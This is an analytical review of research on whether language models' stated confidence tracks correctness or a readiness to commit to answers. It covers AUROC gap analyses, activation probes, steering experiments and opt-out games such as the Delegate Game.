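Kumaran uses the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separates answers the model keeps from those it later withdraws. The second measure, the AUROC for abstention, is the chance that a randomly chosen kept answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen withdrawn one. The decision–truth gap is the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness. A positive gap means confidence predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness.

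The gap averaged +0.16 over 46 comparisons using verbal confidence, which covered different models, question sets, prompts and ways of stating confidence. In Kumaran's 23 comparisons using log-probability confidence, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero. The main prompt included the same warning about errors as in the earlier study. Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the difference between the two kinds of confidence remained.

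The table shows the four direct-answer models on SimpleQA. The third and fourth columns follow from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Abstained | Right, when it kept the answer | Right, when it withdrew the answer | Gap, confidence labels | Gap, numbers from 0 to 100 | Gap, log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 64% | 49% | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
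| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 59% | 53% | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 80% | 57% | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9% | 66% | 49% | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |

For the direct-answer models, verbal confidence labels and log-probability confidence predicted abstention about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73 averaged over both question sets. The labels were worse at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.71 for log-probability confidence. This is why the gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness is larger for the labels.

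In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a larger group of models. They gave 54 open-weight models two-choice questions that people had answered in an earlier study. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for people. The models' answer probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.76 across the 41 models for which the researchers could read them on enough questions.

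### Why a threshold creates a gap

Suppose a model's stated confidence is always accurate and is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the model withdraws every answer below 70%. Its confidence then perfectly predicts whether it keeps or withdraws an answer, with an AUROC of 1. But it predicts whether the answer is correct with an AUROC of only 0.72, because some answers at 60% are right and some at 90% are wrong. This gap of 0.28 is well above the average that Kumaran found, even though the model's confidence is purely an estimate of correctness.

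Kumaran acknowledges that a positive gap doesn't by itself show that confidence contains anything beyond the evidence behind an answer, and responds by analyzing what remains when that evidence is removed. The analysis uses log-probability confidence to represent the evidence. For each direct-answer model and question set, it fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from log-probability confidence, then subtracts the prediction from the actual verbal confidence. If the line predicts a verbal confidence of 80% from a log-probability confidence of 60%, and the model's actual verbal confidence is 95%, the remainder is 15 points.

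The last step is to test whether the remainder predicts correctness or abstention. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence is just a noisy reading of the evidence, the remainder is noise and should predict neither. If verbal confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness. For the labels, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which is about chance. In contrast, the part of log-probability confidence that the labels don't share predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

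### Errors shared by the report and the decision

This reply has a flaw. In Kumaran's noisy-reading account, the model abstains when its verbal confidence, including the noise, falls below a threshold. Noise that raises confidence therefore makes the model more likely to keep its answer, so the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness, as it should under the readiness account. The remainder would predict neither only if the noise affected the model's reported confidence but not its decision.

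A small amount of shared noise would be enough to predict abstention better than chance. If confidence follows a bell curve, the model withdraws half its answers, and noise makes up a tenth of the variance in confidence, the noise alone would predict abstention with an AUROC of about 0.64. Confidence could easily contain this much noise, since log-probability confidence accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance in the labels.

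The noise could also be systematic. A model might treat familiar names in a question as evidence that its answer is correct. It would then report high confidence and keep its answer whenever the names were familiar, even if familiarity had nothing to do with accuracy on these questions. The remainder would look like a willingness to commit, but it would come from a poor estimate of the chance of being right. The analysis therefore gives good evidence that the report and the decision share something unrelated to whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't establish whether that is a willingness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

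Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, and calls verbal confidence a "behaviour-facing confidence signal", a description that fits both possibilities.

In several cases, the remainder predicted correctness worse than chance. Kumaran takes this reversal as strong evidence against the noisy-reading account, but it may result from how the remainder is calculated. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a numeric confidence of 100 for nearly 99% of its valid responses. Subtracting a rising line from a constant gives a falling line, so answers with high log-probability confidence have low remainders. The remainder's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, almost exactly 1 minus the 0.79 for log-probability confidence itself. Kumaran treats this case as unusable, but a scale of ten labels also produces many ties, which could cause a milder version of the same problem.

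The distortion would also lower the remainder's AUROC for abstention, so 0.64 may understate the link. Comparing only answers with nearly the same log-probability confidence would avoid the problem.

### Reasoning models

The subtraction also requires log-probability confidence to be a good stand-in for the evidence. It is a reasonable stand-in for the direct-answer models, where it predicted correctness better than verbal confidence in every case. It is much weaker for reasoning models, because they have usually settled on one option by the time they write the final answer, so the probabilities are close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong.

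Kumaran tried to avoid this problem on two of the question sets by cutting off the written reasoning 95% of the way through and asking for the model's current answer. On SuperGPQA, models often hadn't settled on an answer by then, so Kumaran took the measurement after the reasoning had ended. The labels predicted correctness better than the probabilities did in four of the seven combinations of model and question set for which probabilities were available. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, the labels had an AUROC of 0.69 and the probabilities 0.54.

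After the subtraction, confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But subtracting such a weak measure would also have left most of the information about the model's chance of being right. Kumaran also subtracted the effect of actual correctness, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the example with the 70% threshold, confidence would still predict the decisions perfectly among the correct answers alone.

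The reasoning models did show the basic gap, which was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But a threshold can produce a gap of that size, and for these models the subtraction gives little reason to look for another explanation.

### What the activations predict

Kumaran then looked for a readiness to commit in Gemma 4's activations, recorded just after the model answered a SimpleQA question and before any mention of abstaining. At each layer, he trained one linear classifier (a probe) to predict whether the model would later keep its answer or abstain, and another to predict whether the answer was correct. The best decision probe had an AUROC of about 0.94, while the correctness probes levelled off at about 0.66. A combination of the labels, the numbers and log-probability confidence predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information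 about the decision that was absent from these measures. In Gemma 3, the best decision probe reached 0.95 and the best correctness probe 0.64.

The decision probe's scores in Gemma 4 also fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster contained about 16% of the answers, close to the 15% that Gemma 4 later withdrew. Kumaran concludes that the activations already encode something close to a yes-or-no decision to commit.

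The clusters support that reading, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence for it. Gemma 4's decision in this experiment involved no random sampling, so it depended only on the prompt, and by the time of recording the model had processed every part of the prompt that varies between questions. A probe could therefore in principle predict the decision perfectly. No probe could do the same for correctness, because whether the answer is correct depends on facts that the model may never have learned. A large difference is therefore likely even if the model decides by estimating its chance of being right. It would be fairer to compare the decision probe with one that predicts the model's own judgment of whether its answer is correct.

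The two probes also relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations. Their cosine similarity was −0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. This isn't surprising in Gemma 4, because its decisions to withdraw had very little to do with correctness. It withdrew 14% of its correct answers and 17% of its wrong ones.

As a control, Kumaran trained probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had processed the four answer options or given an answer. These probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of at most 0.68 and correctness with at most 0.53, which suggests that most of the information about the decision appears only once there is an answer. However, some of the improvement from 0.68 to 0.94 could come from processing the options. A probe placed after the options but before the answer would show how much.

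### Steering the decision

The steering experiment in Gemma 4 improves on the one in the earlier study. Kumaran took the difference between average activations after answers with high and low verbal confidence, then removed the part it shared with a similar difference for log-probability confidence. This left a direction specific to verbal confidence, which Kumaran added to the activations at the end of the abstention prompt for 200 other questions.

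Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence made it abstain only slightly less often, perhaps because it already abstained so rarely. Pushing it along the direction specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often it abstained.

In the earlier study, the steering direction came from trials on which the model could abstain, so it might have encoded just a preference for the "abstain" option. The new direction came from activations recorded before the model was told about that option, which makes this explanation much less likely. This is good evidence that whatever distinguishes high from low verbal confidence in Gemma 4 can influence its later decision. It would be useful to compare the result with steering of equal size in a random direction, since any large change to the activations might make the model more cautious.

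However, steering can't show whether the direction represents the model's estimate of its chance of being right or its readiness to commit, because lowering either should increase abstention. Kumaran didn't repeat the experiment in Gemma 3 because the directions for the two kinds of confidence were too similar in that model to separate cleanly.

### Other accounts of stated confidence

Three months earlier, Kumaran had interpreted similar evidence differently. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) concluded that Gemma 3 forms its confidence as it answers and retrieves it when asked. Steering the activations at the line break after the answer changed the model's stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the point where the model states its confidence, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Moving the line-break activations from a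 low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

The earlier study also found that these activations explained much of the variation in verbal confidence that log-probabilities did not, and interpreted this as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer's quality. The later study attributes the extra variation to readiness to commit. In its remainder analysis, that variation hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so "sophisticated" seems generous. But the choice of questions matters, since Gemma 3's labels had an AUROC of 0.71 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA and only 0.56 on SimpleQA.

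Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's activations contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence fails to reflect. They studied three smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One direction in the activations predicted how often the model answered a question correctly, another predicted the confidence it stated, and the two were nearly at right angles. Reading the first direction and steering the stated confidence to match improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This is independent evidence that accuracy and stated confidence can be represented separately inside a model, but the models never had to decide whether to keep or withdraw an answer, so the experiments don't test readiness to commit.

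*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes closer by following answers through a conversation. Tran trained a probe to recognise correct first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it corrected one. The probe seemed to track whichever answer the model settled on, not whether that answer was true. Verbal confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was steady or rising.

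The finding about the probe is fragile, since it had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold on new questions in four other models. Tran also measured persistence through a conversation, which isn't quite the same as a decision to show someone an answer. The study did include an option to abstain, and Qwen2.5-7B's use of it carried some information about accuracy. The model abstained on 94% of 81 errors that it had repeated when asked again, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct.

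### Games borrowed from animal research

Other researchers have adapted opt-out tests without asking models to state their confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, in which a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. The model has seen a record of the teammate's right and wrong answers, and its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. A correct answer counts the same whoever gives it, so the game has a clear betting threshold: the model should delegate when its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. Both options are uncertain, as in the macaques' choice between skill and chance.

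Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions beforehand and used those results to check whether the model kept the questions it could answer. A model might succeed by using cues that a question is hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic and length. Many of the 17 models did slightly better than those features could explain. The partial correlation between answering correctly beforehand and keeping the question never exceeded 0.3. Where answer probabilities were available, the model's uncertainty in the first test predicted its decisions somewhat better, with correlations up to nearly 0.5.

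Many models also followed misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numeric answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5 points on one question set and 9 on another. Newer models generally did better, but OpenAI's tended to answer too many questions themselves. Ackerman suspects that training had made them generally reluctant to delegate, which in wagering terms is a betting bias.

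Another game, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it must work out what it probably said and avoid it. Ackerman measured how much more often models changed their answers in the game than when told only that their first response had been lost. Many models did change their answers more often in the game, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both question sets couldn't be explained by simpler strategies, such as choosing at random or picking an implausible option.

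*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which a model selects one of two questions. The task has two scores, which resemble the two halves of the decision–truth gap. The first is how often the model selects the question it had earlier given higher confidence. The second, calculated on pairs where the model gets exactly one question right, is how often it selects that question. A model with a high first score and a low second score would choose consistently with its reported confidence but misjudge which questions it can answer correctly.

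Hou and colleagues had 54 models place wagers in a written version of the artificial grammar task. After classifying each string of letters, the model staked one or two imaginary sweets. Thirty-seven models staked the same amount every time, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 87% of the strings correctly but always staked one sweet.

Much of this had nothing to do with confidence. The researchers repeated the task with 51 models, using the letters A and B for the two stakes and swapping which letter meant which amount. Thirty models picked the same letter at least 90% of the time, whatever it stood for. Kumaran's prompts always used A for committing and B for abstaining, so a preference for one letter could have changed how often the models in that study abstained, though it wouldn't by itself make verbal confidence predict which answers they withdrew. Swapping the letters on half the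 trials would remove this concern.

### Telling readiness apart from confidence

Even if a model abstains mostly when its stated confidence is low, the two measures could share an error. Anyone who uses them to find out what a model knows therefore has to check each against questions with known answers. On such questions, Gemma 4's answers were right 53% of the time when it withdrew them and 59% when it kept them, so its abstentions revealed almost nothing about its knowledge. GPT-4o's abstentions were more useful, because 80% of the answers it kept were right, but so were 57% of those it withdrew.

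For models that answer directly, log-probability confidence is the better guide to correctness when it is available. For reasoning models, stated confidence may be the best available measure, but it needs checking on the kind of question people will use it for.

Changing the stakes could distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness. On each trial, before asking for the model's confidence, the experimenter would tell it whether an error carries a small or a large penalty. The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty, so an estimate of correctness should stay the same, while readiness to commit should fall when the penalty is larger. Kumaran's cautious and neutral prompts can't provide this test because the model stated its confidence before seeing either of them.

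An equivalent experiment in people would have to collect a confidence rating before the person knows about the bet. But people would expect the bet after the first trial, and they would remember their ratings and try to bet consistently with them. The experimenter could instead show the same stimuli on two well-separated occasions, disguising the order, and collect ratings on one and bets on the other. Repeating each stimulus many times would also show how often the person gets it right, which measures the evidence more directly than log-probabilities do.

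Animals can't give a rating, so the first measure would have to come from the brain. In rats, a researcher could estimate confidence from orbitofrontal activity soon after the choice, then compare how well this estimate predicts waiting time with how well it predicts correctness. The researcher could also vary the size of the reward and reveal it only after recording that activity, which would change how long the rat is willing to wait without changing its chance of being right.
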